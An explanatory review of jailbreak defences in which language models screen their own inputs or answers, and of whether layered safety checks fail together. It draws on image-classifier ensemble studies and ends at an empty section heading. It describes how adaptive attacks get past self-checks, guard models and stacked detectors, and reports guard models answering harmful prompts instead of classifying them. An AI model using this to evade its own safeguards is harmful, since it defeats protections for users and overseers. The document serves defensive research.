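# Language models that screen their own inputs, and whether layered safety checks fail together

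## How a model checks its own input, and what an independent check would be

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Developers train these models to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks, but also to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as making weapons or defrauding people. Some users look for wordings that get a harmful answer anyway, and they often succeed. One type of defence uses a language model to check the request, or the finished answer, for signs of harm. Often the same model both answers and checks. This takes little work, because the developer only has to write an instruction and doesn't have to train anything new. It is less clear how much protection the check adds, since a wording that gets past the model when it answers might also get past it when it checks.

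### Weights, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The model uses these weights and the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same request can therefore get different answers, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output.

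Training has two main stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which predicts text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adjusts the model's weights using far fewer examples, so that it behaves like an assistant. Any such further adjustment is called fine-tuning. The model also learns most of its refusals, the answers that decline a harmful request, during post-training.

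A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer out of a model whose developers trained it to refuse. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of safeguards, write the attacker's aim as a search for the prompt $P$ that maximises

$$\Pr_{R \sim \text{LLM}(P)}[\text{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}]$$

Here $G$ is the attacker's harmful goal, $R$ is a response sampled from the model, and JUDGE determines whether $R$ serves $G$. The formula contains a probability because sampling is random, so a given prompt may work one time in fifty.

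A safeguard is any mechanism that makes this search harder, and the target model is the model that answers the user and that the safeguards protect. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the safeguard lets the exchange through and the target still produces something harmful. These conditions can conflict, because a disguise heavy enough to hide a request from the safeguard may also hide it from the target, in which case the attacker gets nothing useful.

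The usual measure is the attack success rate. Some researchers count the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer on at least one attempt, while others count the share of all attempts that get one. The same system can score very differently on the two counts.

### Where the check sits

A check that runs before the answer reads only the request. It uses the least compute, because a blocked request never reaches the target model, but it has to predict what the target would have written, and it reads the attacker's text word for word. A check that runs after the answer reads the target's actual output. This uses compute on answers that may be discarded, but the attacker no longer writes the checker's input directly. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, tested checkers that read the input only, the output only, or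 both. Reading both gives the checker the most context, but it uses the most compute and exposes the checker to the user's text again.

A check can also happen during the target model's generation. Software may read the model's internal state as it runs, or the developer may instruct the model to write out a judgement of the request and then answer or refuse in the same output. The second method is a fused check, because a single generation produces both the verdict and the answer. A separate check produces its verdict in its own call, to either the same model or a different one.

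A self-check is any safeguard in which the target model judges the request or its own answer. Its miss rate has to be read alongside its false alarm rate, because a check that blocks everything misses nothing. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 judge whether answers written by Llama 2 were harmful. When the question about harm came before the answer, the model flagged 96% of the harmful answers and 42% of the harmless ones. When the question came after the answer, it flagged 98% of the harmful answers and 9% of the harmless ones. The model's weights were the same in both versions, so the accuracy of a self-check depends partly on how the question is put.

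### What the checker shares with the target

In a fused check, the most tightly coupled arrangement, the model judges a request and answers it in the same response. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, a defence that places an instruction before the user's text telling the model to analyse the request for harm and then respond accordingly. The judgement and the answer share weights, input text and the random draw. Intention Analysis, described in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), separates the two slightly by having the model state the purpose of the request in one turn of a conversation and answer in the next.

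Running the check in a fresh call makes it more independent. Phute and colleagues paste the finished answer into a new prompt and give it to another instance of a model, possibly the same one. Even if the weights are the same, the new prompt leaves out the original request, along with any role-play or pressure it contained.

A guard model is a separate model that classifies requests or answers as harmful or harmless. Developers often make one by fine-tuning a general model. Llama Guard 2, for example, was fine-tuned from Llama 3, so a developer who uses it to screen inputs to Llama 3 is relying on two models that share a pretraining run. Some of the original model's behavior can remain after fine-tuning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that two guard models sometimes answered harmful prompts like a chat assistant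 instead of classifying them. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. The researchers suspect that guards fine-tuned from chat models are more prone to this than guards trained from scratch.

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that reads the target's activations, the numbers the model computes on its way to the next token. It is hard to rank by how much it shares with the target, because it has its own few parameters and plays no part in generating the answer, but all its information about the request has passed through the target's weights. If a disguised harmful request produces the same activations as a harmless one, the probe can't tell them apart.

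A checker from another model family, built by a different developer with different training data, shares no weights with the target, though the two training sets probably include much of the same internet text. A hand-written rule has even less in common with the target. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a rule layer on the proposed actions of AI agents. The layer consists of 174 text patterns and reads no model output. It misses an action when no pattern matches, and a language model has no particular reason to miss the same action.

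*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating how much shared weights matter for shared weaknesses. The team took small, one-billion-parameter models from 25 mixtures of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs per mixture that differed only in their random seed. Each of the 75 base models then went through the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order. The team sampled 20 responses from each of the 150 resulting models to each of some 3,200 jailbreak prompts, and compared how often each prompt got past each model's refusals.

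Two post-trained copies of one pretraining run agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for two runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. A shared pretraining run therefore adds a good deal of shared weakness, while a shared data mixture adds little. Even 0.779 is high, partly because some jailbreaks are strong against every model and some requests are easy to refuse. When the team subtracted the general strength of each jailbreak and the general difficulty of each request, on the subset of prompts where this was possible, the extra agreement from sharing a run rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

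This evidence is only suggestive for self-checks, because all 150 models had the same architecture and the same job, answering users. A checker does a different job, and that might matter more than where its weights came from.

### The arithmetic of two layers

The argument for stacking safeguards is usually called defence in depth. According to the *Second Key Update* (2025) of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, developers now combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that no single failure is decisive. The layers are often compared to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which multiplying the failure probabilities of several layers yields a one in ten billion chance that they all fail, a calculation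 that assumes the layers fail independently.

Say that a layer misses when it lets a harmful attack through, and that two layers miss a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of some set of attacks. They are independent if knowing that one missed an attack tells you nothing about whether the other did. Then they both miss a share $p_1 p_2$. In general the answer also depends on the phi coefficient, written $\varphi$, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no outcomes. Its numerator is the actual joint miss rate minus $p_1 p_2$, and its denominator is the product of the standard deviations, $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$. Rearranging gives

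$$P_{\text{joint}} = p_1 p_2 + \varphi \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For two layers that each miss 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. At $\varphi = 0.5$ the joint miss rate is therefore 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%.

| $\varphi$ | Attacks that both layers miss | Share of one layer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
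| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A moderate-sounding correlation thus makes attacks more than five times as likely to get past both layers as they would be under independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) stress in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that the second layer still helps if it blocks any attack that the other admits. Measured rates can be close to those in the example. In Yang's test, two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence.

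Phi can be misleading because it can reach 1 only when both layers miss equally often. If one layer misses 1% and the other 10%, the highest possible value is about 0.30. That can look like a mild correlation, but at that value the weaker layer misses everything the stronger layer misses, so it adds nothing.

A positive phi does not prove that two checkers share a mechanism. Suppose a fifth of the attacks are hard and the rest are easy. Two checkers with nothing in common catch every easy attack, and each independently misses half of the hard ones. Each checker then misses 10% of all attacks. Both miss a quarter of the hard attacks, which is 5% of the total, so phi is 0.44. This correlation comes entirely from the difference in difficulty. "Co-failure" is a neutral term for two checkers missing the same attack, and any explanation of why they both missed it needs separate evidence.

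The formula also assumes that both layers evaluate the same input, but in a real stack one layer may rewrite the prompt before the next receives it. A harmful request is missed only if both layers fail to block it, whereas either layer alone can block a harmless one, so a second layer tends to increase false alarms. If each layer wrongly blocks 10% of harmless requests, together they block 19% when their errors are independent. Positive correlation reduces this figure, to 14.5% at $\varphi = 0.5$.

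### Why the average does not settle security

All these rates are averages over some set of attacks. Yang states that such a figure describes the test set and gives no protection against someone who aims at the inputs that every layer misses. Suppose a stack lets through one prompt in a million, and one person finds a wording that works and posts it online. Others can then reuse that wording, so the average no longer describes the traffic the stack receives. The stack's security depends on whether any attacks pass every layer and how hard they are to find.

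Even an unskilled attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 63%. At 5.5% per attempt, it would be 99.7%. The expected number of attempts needed for one success would drop from 100 to about 18, which is a real difference, but a script could easily make 100 attempts.

A deterministic check returns the same verdict on the same text every time, so a blocked attacker has to change the text. In a fused check, each retry samples a new verdict along with a new answer, so the same text may pass on a later attempt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Depth, Not Breadth* that safety results usually report the average over attempts, while a persistent attacker gets the best result from all their attempts.

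A static attack is one prepared without regard to the defence it meets. More capable attackers use adaptive attacks, which draw on knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. The strength of an adaptive attack depends on whether the attacker can see the weights, a score, or only the replies. An attacker who can see nothing of the real system can still build an attack on a different one and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works on both.

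For these reasons, Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that people often conflate. The first is whether an attacker who tailors a separate prompt to each safeguard can get the same harmful requests past both. The second is whether a single prompt gets past both, which is what the formula describes. The third is what happens when someone attacks the assembled stack. A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another.

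The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some systems were much harder to break than others, with a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed for two models released six months apart. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI found that the cost of attacking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. For two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated 14,000 dollars.

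### Two expectations about a second look

Some expect a second look by the same model to catch what the first missed. The best argument for this is that models often recognise attacks they fall for. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 prompts from one automated jailbreak method. The model identified 84% as harmful when asked to judge them, but resisted only 8% when asked to respond to them. With another method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recognised every attack but resisted only 34%.

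One plausible reason for such a gap, suggested by Phute and colleagues, is that a response that opens by agreeing tends to go on agreeing to stay coherent, while a fresh call starts without that opening. Work on model internals suggests another. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the activation patterns for "this is harmful" and "refuse" diverge, most strongly in the late layers. It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal pattern whether or not the harm signal is present. If so, a question that draws directly on the harm signal could detect harmful requests that the model would otherwise fail to refuse.

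The rival expectation is that whatever misleads the model also misleads its check. Conor McCauley and Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer argue this in *Same Model, Different Hat* (2025) about OpenAI's Guardrails framework, which uses language models to detect jailbreaks. If the same type of model writes the answers and judges them, they write, "both can be compromised in the same way". A request may depend on knowledge the model lacks, or be disguised in a way the model does not recognize. A model that cannot make sense of a request at all cannot help with it either, so the worrying cases are probably requests that the model works out while answering but not when asked for a quick verdict.

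The recognition gap is weak evidence that the check fails independently of the target. In the Qwen example, the target fails on 92% of the prompts and the check on 16%. Both would fail on 14.7% of prompts if their failures were independent, and on 16% if they overlapped completely. These rates are so close because the target fails so often, which makes the two cases nearly indistinguishable. The check helps a great deal here because it fails much less often than the target, but the figures don't show whether it fails on different prompts.

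Those prompts were also not adapted to the check, because their makers wanted a harmful answer and had no reason to fool a checker. Both expectations could therefore be right, but about different attackers. An attacker who also targets the check needs a single text that gets a harmful answer from the target and gets past the checker. Brown and colleagues expected this to be easiest when the checker and the target read the same input. Shared weights may make it even easier, because an attacker who has a copy of the target to practise on also has a copy of the checker.

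## Combined defences for image classifiers, tested in 2017

Researchers studied whether several weak checks add up to a strong one in image classifiers before they studied it in chatbots. An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. Small changes to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the classifier return the wrong label. Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example. By 2017 researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and others had broken many of them one at a time. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether such defences work better together, which to their knowledge nobody had done.

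### Distortion as the attacker's cost

The attacker starts from a picture $x$ that the classifier gets right and looks for a nearby picture $x^*$ that it gets wrong. The team measured "nearby" by the L2 distance,

$$d(x^*, x) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x^*_i - x_i)^2}$$

where each $x_i$ is one brightness value in the picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. A good defence forces the attacker to distort the picture more, and eventually a person would notice. Distortion is therefore a measure of the attacker's cost, much as the number of attempts or the money spent is for jailbreaks.

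The experiments used two standard collections of small pictures. MNIST contains grey handwritten digits with 784 brightness values each, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes with 3,072 values each. With no defence in place, the attack needed an average distortion of 1.38 on MNIST and 0.214 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a picture, these distortions would change every value by about 5% of the full range on MNIST and about 0.4% on CIFAR-10, or one step on the usual scale of 256 levels.

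To find $x^*$, the team ran an optimiser that adjusts a trial picture $x'$ to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot J(F(x'), y)$$

The first term keeps the change small. In the second, $F(x')$ is the classifier's output and $J$ is a penalty that stays high until the classifier makes the mistake the attacker wants. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. For each defence, the team sampled 100 test pictures, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and attacked each of the rest for up to three minutes.

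The attacks in these tests were adaptive, because the attacker had the weights and knew the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) wrote that any proposal for a defence must include an attempt at an adaptive attack. In their account, the attacker starts work only after the designers have fully specified the defence, and must account for any later changes to it.

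### Three combinations

The table gives the average distortion that the attack needed in each case.

| Combination | Pictures | No combination | Strongest part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists plus a generalist | MNIST | 3.65 | – | 3.87 |
| Three unrelated detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

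Feature squeezing, designed by Weilin Xu and colleagues, runs the classifier on three versions of a picture: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy in which each pixel takes the median value of its neighbourhood. If the label probabilities differ too much between versions, the system rejects the picture. Xu's team combined the two treatments because reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. Against static attacks, their detector was correct 99.74% of the time on an even mix of clean and adversarial pictures.

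The adaptive attack got past the combined defence on every picture. On MNIST, it needed 23% more distortion than against colour reduction alone, but on CIFAR-10 it needed less. This is odd because a picture that passes the combined check must get nearly the same label probabilities in all three versions, so it should almost always fool the reduced-colour classifier too. Each figure is the smallest distortion the attack found, and smaller ones may exist. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed some, because rounding the colours removes the gradient that the optimiser uses to decide how to change each pixel. If so, the 0.945 overstates how strong colour reduction was.

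The second combination, by Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné, has one generalist classifier and, for the ten digits of MNIST, twenty specialists. Each specialist knows only some of the digits, grouped by which ones attacks tend to confuse. If the generalist and every specialist that knows a digit agree on it, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise it averages the outputs of all the classifiers, which lowers its confidence, and it can reject a picture when its confidence is low. The attacker had to get all the relevant classifiers to agree on a particular wrong digit, with more confidence than the system usually has on clean pictures. This took only 6% more distortion than doing much the same to a single classifier. Both attacks required more distortion than the 1.38 in the first row because the attacker's goal was harder.

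Those two systems had parts designed to work together. For the third, the team took three detectors from separate research groups and rejected a picture if any of them raised an alarm. Most stacks of safeguards around a language model work the same way. To attack the combination, the team merged the classifier and the detectors into one larger classifier with an extra label for "adversarial", then searched for pictures that it labelled wrongly but not as adversarial. The required distortion rose by about 60%, from 0.11 with no defence to 0.18, which is still less than one brightness step per value. That comparison overstates the benefit of combining detectors, because the team reports that getting past all three took only slightly more distortion than getting past the strongest one alone.

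### What transferred between the detectors

To find out why the third combination added so little, He and colleagues built examples to fool each detector separately, then tested them on the other two. They name each detector after its original paper's lead author.

| Examples made against | Get past Gong | Get past Metzen | Get past Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
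| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector is by far the weakest. It catches only 4% of the examples made against Gong's and 8% of those made against Metzen's, so it adds almost nothing to either. Examples made against Feinman's detector usually fail to fool the other two, presumably because it is easy to fool. The transfer rate between two safeguards therefore depends on which one the examples were made against, and a single rate for the pair would hide this.

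The three detectors also differ in what they share with the classifier they protect. Gong's is a separate classifier that takes the picture itself as input, which makes it similar to a guard model. Metzen's and Feinman's use the protected classifier's internal layers, as a hidden-state probe does. Examples made against Metzen's detector got past Feinman's 92% of the time, slightly less often than examples made against Gong's, at 96%. If shared internals made detectors fail together, the examples made against Metzen's should have got past more often. In this small comparison, a detector's strength mattered more than its input.

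Transfer weakens a combination because an example made to beat one defence can also beat another. The team offers this only as "one possible reason" for their result, and the caution is right. The table has no baseline showing how often each detector misses examples not aimed at any detector, so it is hard to tell whether 43% is high. Gong's and Metzen's detectors also each stopped about half of the examples made against the other, so together they would have given real protection against someone who aimed at only one. The successful attack aimed at all three detectors at once, so it needed only a picture within reach that all three accept, whether or not examples transfer between them. In terms of the distinction that Alotaibi and Ahmed draw for language models, a transfer rate is little guide to what happens when someone attacks the assembled stack.

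### The reply: use many more, and more varied, defences

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, replied that the 2017 study had combined too few defences. They said it used fewer than three, although one of the study's tests used three detectors and another used 21 classifiers. Their own system, Athena, uses 72 classifiers on MNIST, each trained on pictures altered in a different way, such as by rotating, shifting, blurring or adding noise. It then combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. The idea is that a distortion tuned to fool one classifier will not still work after most of the other alterations.

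Athena did very well against attackers who did not know about it. On one set of examples made against the undefended classifier, it raised accuracy from 3.43% to 98.56%. Other attackers could query Athena, train a substitute model on its answers and attack the substitute. In 28 of 36 such tests, Athena's majority vote still labelled more than 70% of the pictures correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of Athena cut its accuracy to 6% when allowed large distortions, with an L2 norm up to that of the original picture.

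Meng and colleagues gave two answers to that last result. The first was that each such example took about 610 seconds to make, which hinders an attacker who needs thousands of examples much more than one who needs a few. The second was that an added detector caught 89.8% of the examples. However, that figure comes from a static attack, one that did not try to evade the detector. The code reference in the later version of the paper, *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020), shows that the detector was Feinman's, the weakest of the three that the 2017 study had already beaten in combination.

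The later version adds tests on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes, using 22 classifiers. An attacker with full knowledge fooled the vote on 7.4% of pictures with a small distortion allowance and 71.8% with the largest. The 7.4% figure is the best evidence for Athena, but it depends on a fairly crude attack, which added up single steps aimed at one classifier after another. Earlier, He and colleagues had warned that the single-step method used here can fail where a longer search succeeds. In a separate test with a better optimiser, attacks succeeded more often, without larger distortions, as the attacker learned about more of the 22 classifiers.

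### Later tests of diverse ensembles

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. They reported that the share of new defences with an adaptive evaluation had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But these evaluations were often weak, because designers would reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

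Athena was not among the thirteen, but three other ensembles were. Their results are given as accuracy when the attacker may change each brightness value by at most a fixed amount. For an ensemble whose members each learned a different yes-or-no task, accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. For another, whose members store their weights at different precisions, it fell to 1.5%. The third had members trained to disagree about the less likely labels, and its designers reported 48%. Tripling the attack's step size cut this to 26%, and running the attack for 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack and then adding a different method brought it to zero. Most of the apparent protection had come from stopping the attack too early. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that claims for such techniques need a strong adaptive test, not that the techniques are worthless.

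Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to stop attacks from transferring between classifiers. Their paper, *DVERGE*, starts from the idea that classifiers trained on the same pictures learn the same faint patterns, which predict the label but mean nothing to a person. An attack that exploits such a pattern in one classifier therefore works on others. DVERGE trains each member of an ensemble on adversarial examples made from the other members, so that they rely on different patterns. This nearly eliminated transfer between members and made the ensemble much more resistant to attacks built on outside models.

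Reducing transfer between an ensemble's members does not necessarily protect it from direct attack, so transfer can't be the whole reason that ensembles fail. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) tested several diversity-trained ensembles, including DVERGE, and found that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness of every one. The robustness of most fell to zero or close to it on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel value by 2% of the range. The attack often succeeded while most members still gave the right label, because these systems average their members' outputs and a few very wrong members can outweigh the rest. An attacker can't succeed this way against a stack in which any single check can block a request, so the result is weaker evidence about such safeguards.

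BaRT is the defence most similar to Athena that has been thoroughly re-tested. It applies many random alterations to a picture and averages one classifier's verdicts on the results. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) made a defence of this type as strong as they could. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, its accuracy was 70% under a standard attack and 6% under their improved attack. On CIFAR-10 it kept about 30%. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites a similar figure, 29%, as a sign that BaRT is one of the few defences to keep some robustness under a tailored attack. Athena trains a separate classifier for each alteration, so it could do better or worse.

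Randomness has misled evaluators in other designs too. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that ensembles that pick a member at random for each picture are easier to fool than a single classifier trained on adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) described an attack that cut a newer ensemble's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. One of the defence's designers found that the first version of the attack had a bug that allowed larger distortions than the rules permitted. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but errors like this can make a defence look weaker than it is, just as other errors can make one look stronger.

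### From pictures to text

A defence's success rate against static attacks was a poor guide to how it would perform against attacks designed to beat it, even when the defence combined several parts. The same caution applies to language models, and researchers have since re-tested their defences with attacks designed to beat them. Tests also need to compare a combination with its strongest single part, because any combination looks good compared with no defence.

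The image distortion distances, 0.18 against 0.11, have no counterpart in text. An altered picture has to pass for the original, so its maker works within a distortion limit. Someone writing a jailbreak can reword the whole request, at any length, as long as the answer is useful, which leaves far more room to search. The search itself is harder, though, because words cannot be changed by tiny amounts to see which direction helps. The goal is usually harder too, because a jailbreak has to get past the checks and still be clear enough for the target model to give a useful answer, while in most of these tests any wrong label counted as success.

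These attackers also had access to every weight in the system, whereas users of a hosted chatbot usually see only its replies. Warren He and colleagues justified assuming this access on the grounds that adversarial examples often transfer between models. For language models, the strength of that argument depends on how well jailbreaks transfer. An attacker facing a self-check on a model with public weights doesn't need transfer and is in much the same position as the attackers in the 2017 tests.

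## Intention Analysis, in which the model states the purpose of a request before answering

Many jailbreaks hide a harmful request inside a long, harmless-looking scenario, such as a story or a role for the model to play. Zhang and colleagues argue that these jailbreaks work because models follow the scenario and lose track of the request. Their defence, Intention Analysis, has the target model state the purpose of a request before answering it. It needs no training and no second model, so any protection it adds must come from the target model's own weights.

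### How the two stages work

In the first stage, software puts an instruction in front of the user's text and sends both to the target model. The instruction asks for the essential intention of the query, "with a focus on safety, ethics, and legality". It tells the model not to answer yet, and to begin its reply with "The essential intention of the query is". In the second stage, the software sends the whole conversation back with a new instruction, which tells the model to answer the query while keeping to its own safety restrictions. In symbols,

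$$R_1 = \text{LLM}(P_{sys},\ I_1 \oplus P_{usr})$$

$$R_2 = \text{LLM}(P_{sys},\ I_1 \oplus P_{usr},\ R_1,\ I_2)$$

Here $P_{sys}$ is the developer's standing instructions, $P_{usr}$ is the user's text, $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the two added instructions, and $\oplus$ joins two texts. $R_1$ is the analysis and $R_2$ is the final answer.

The attacker's text is an input to both stages, so any role-play or pressure in it is still there when the model writes its answer. Phute and colleagues' check, by contrast, omits the original request. No software reads the analysis, $R_1$, which is a description rather than a yes-or-no verdict and can affect the answer only by being in the model's context. If the model names a harmful purpose and then answers anyway, no separate step blocks the answer.

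The team also tried a one-pass version that uses less compute. The model gets a single instruction to identify the intention, consider whether it breaks any guidelines and then respond, which makes this a fused check like SAGE.

### Results on the original models

The original tests are now mainly of historical interest, because the eight models date from 2023 and early 2024. The team used five sets of attacks. DAN contains 1,560 prompts built from jailbreaks shared online, and SAP200 contains 1,600 prompts written partly by software. DeepInception puts every request into one fixed template. GCG and AutoDAN use a model's weights to search automatically for a wording that works. The models ran at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from sampling, so the attack success rate here is the share of prompts that got a harmful answer on a single try.

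Intention Analysis cut the average attack success rate from 72.7% to 3.79% on the five weaker models and from 13.8% to 0.1% on the three stronger ones. Simpler methods did nearly as well on the stronger models. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, the average rate was 0.13% with only a reminder to be responsible, compared with 0.06% with Intention Analysis.

The scoring may overstate how well the defence works. For every set except DAN, the team counted an answer as safe if it contained any of 27 phrases, including "illegal", "unethical" and "As an AI". The first instruction steers the model towards talking about ethics and legality, so an answer that added a moral caveat and then helped would have counted as safe. For the DAN prompts, GPT-3.5 rated how harmful each answer was, and it agreed with two human annotators about 96% of the time. The rate of harmful answers on those prompts still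 fell from 48.4% to 3.42% for Vicuna-7B, one of the weaker models, so most of the effect is probably real.

### Other ways for a model to screen itself

Zhang and colleagues compared Intention Analysis with several other methods that use only the target model. Input Check asks the model whether a request is harmful before answering. The team adapted this question from Self Defense, which Phute and colleagues designed to check finished answers. Self-Reminder, designed by Yueqi Xie and colleagues, only adds text telling the model to be responsible. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna-7B, in percent. The DAN and SAP200 columns come from comparisons that mostly used random samples of 320 prompts.

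| Defence | GCG | DAN | SAP200 | DeepInception | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 48.4 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Input Check | 13.0 | 19.0 | 58.1 | 53.0 | 100 |
| Self Defense | 24.0 | 31.3 | 53.2 | – | – |
| Self-Reminder | 11.0 | 45.3 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 98.5 |
| Intention Analysis | 0 | 3.42 | 0.31 | 0 | 10.5 |

The same weights produced every row, so results depend heavily on how the developer uses the model. They also depend on which model is used. Phute and colleagues had good results with Llama 2, but with Vicuna-7B the same method failed to stop more than half of the SAP200 attacks.

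The Input Check figures need care. On Llama2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate for DAN prompts is 1.02% with no defence and 7.50% with Input Check. A check that only blocks requests can't raise the rate, so the figures may count every request that passed the check, including those the target model would have refused. For Vicuna-13B, the team reports two rates for DAN prompts, 7.19% on the full set and 53.9% on the sample, too far apart for sampling to explain.

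On either count, the AutoDAN result for Vicuna-7B means that the model passed every prompt as harmless and answered every one. This matches the pessimistic expectation about self-checks, but it does not show that the shared weights caused the failures. Both failure rates are 100%, so the correlation between them (phi) is undefined, and any checker that passed every prompt would have produced the same figures, even one with separate weights.

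The results for Llama2-7B-Chat could have been more informative, because AutoDAN succeeded 44% of the time without the check and 43% with it. If the 43% counts harmful answers from the whole system, nearly every prompt that beat the model also got past the check. If it counts only the prompts that the check passed, the model and the check could have failed on entirely different prompts.

The one-pass version gave mixed results. On SAP200, Vicuna-13B did about equally well with one pass (1.13%) or two (1.12%). For ChatGLM-6B, one pass cut the rate only from 45.8% to 39.0%, while two passes cut it to 6.12%. The separate call may not explain this gap, because the one-pass instruction also lets the model skip explaining the intention, so the model may have written no analysis for its answer to build on. A fair test of the separate call would make the model write out its analysis in both versions.

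### Naming a purpose is not the same as judging it

The original paper's best argument for self-screening comes from SAP200, where most of the models named more than 90% of the hidden intentions but, without a defence, gave safe answers only about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most models can more easily state a harmful intention than respond to it safely. Ding and colleagues later found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On this view, the defence only has to make the model use information it already has.

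However, the 90% figure depends on a very loose measure. The team counted an intention as successfully named if the reply began with the words the instruction had asked for. They report that these replies went on to analyse the intention correctly, but they give no numbers for this, and one of their own examples suggests otherwise. ChatGLM-6B described a request for help with forcing residents out of their homes as a request for guidance on demolishing a neighbourhood while ensuring the residents' safety. This reply would count as a success because it has the right opening.

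The measure also errs in the other direction, because it counted Llama2-7B-Chat's frequent first-stage refusals as failures to name the intention. Llama3-8B-Instruct refused so consistently at that stage that the team excluded it from the analysis. The measure mostly reflects how well a model follows a formatting instruction.

A model can correctly identify a request's harmful intention and still give a harmful answer. Among the models that named nearly every intention, the share of harmful final answers ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B-Chat. Zhang and colleagues attribute this range to differences in how safe the models already were. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model's rate of harmful answers without the defense is a poor predictor of its rate with it. On SAP200, DeepSeek-67B-Chat went from 82.4% to 1.56%, while ChatGLM-6B started lower, at 45.8%, and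 ended higher, at 6.12%. Perhaps some models follow the second instruction more closely.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, found a clearer case of models recognising harm without refusing. They fine-tuned two newer models on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, plus ten examples of refusals. Intention Analysis then reduced harmful answers only from 71% to 62% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 70% to 54% on Qwen-2.5-7B. In one of their examples, the model correctly identified the request as harmful in its analysis but complied anyway. When they compared the models' token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, the largest changes were in the first few tokens of an answer. This suggests that the training mostly changed how the models begin their answers and left their ability to recognise harm largely intact.

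A system that blocked requests based on the analysis would have caught that example. Intention Analysis leaves the decision to the model that the attacker has already tampered with, so the correct analysis had no effect.

### What is left when the analysis is removed

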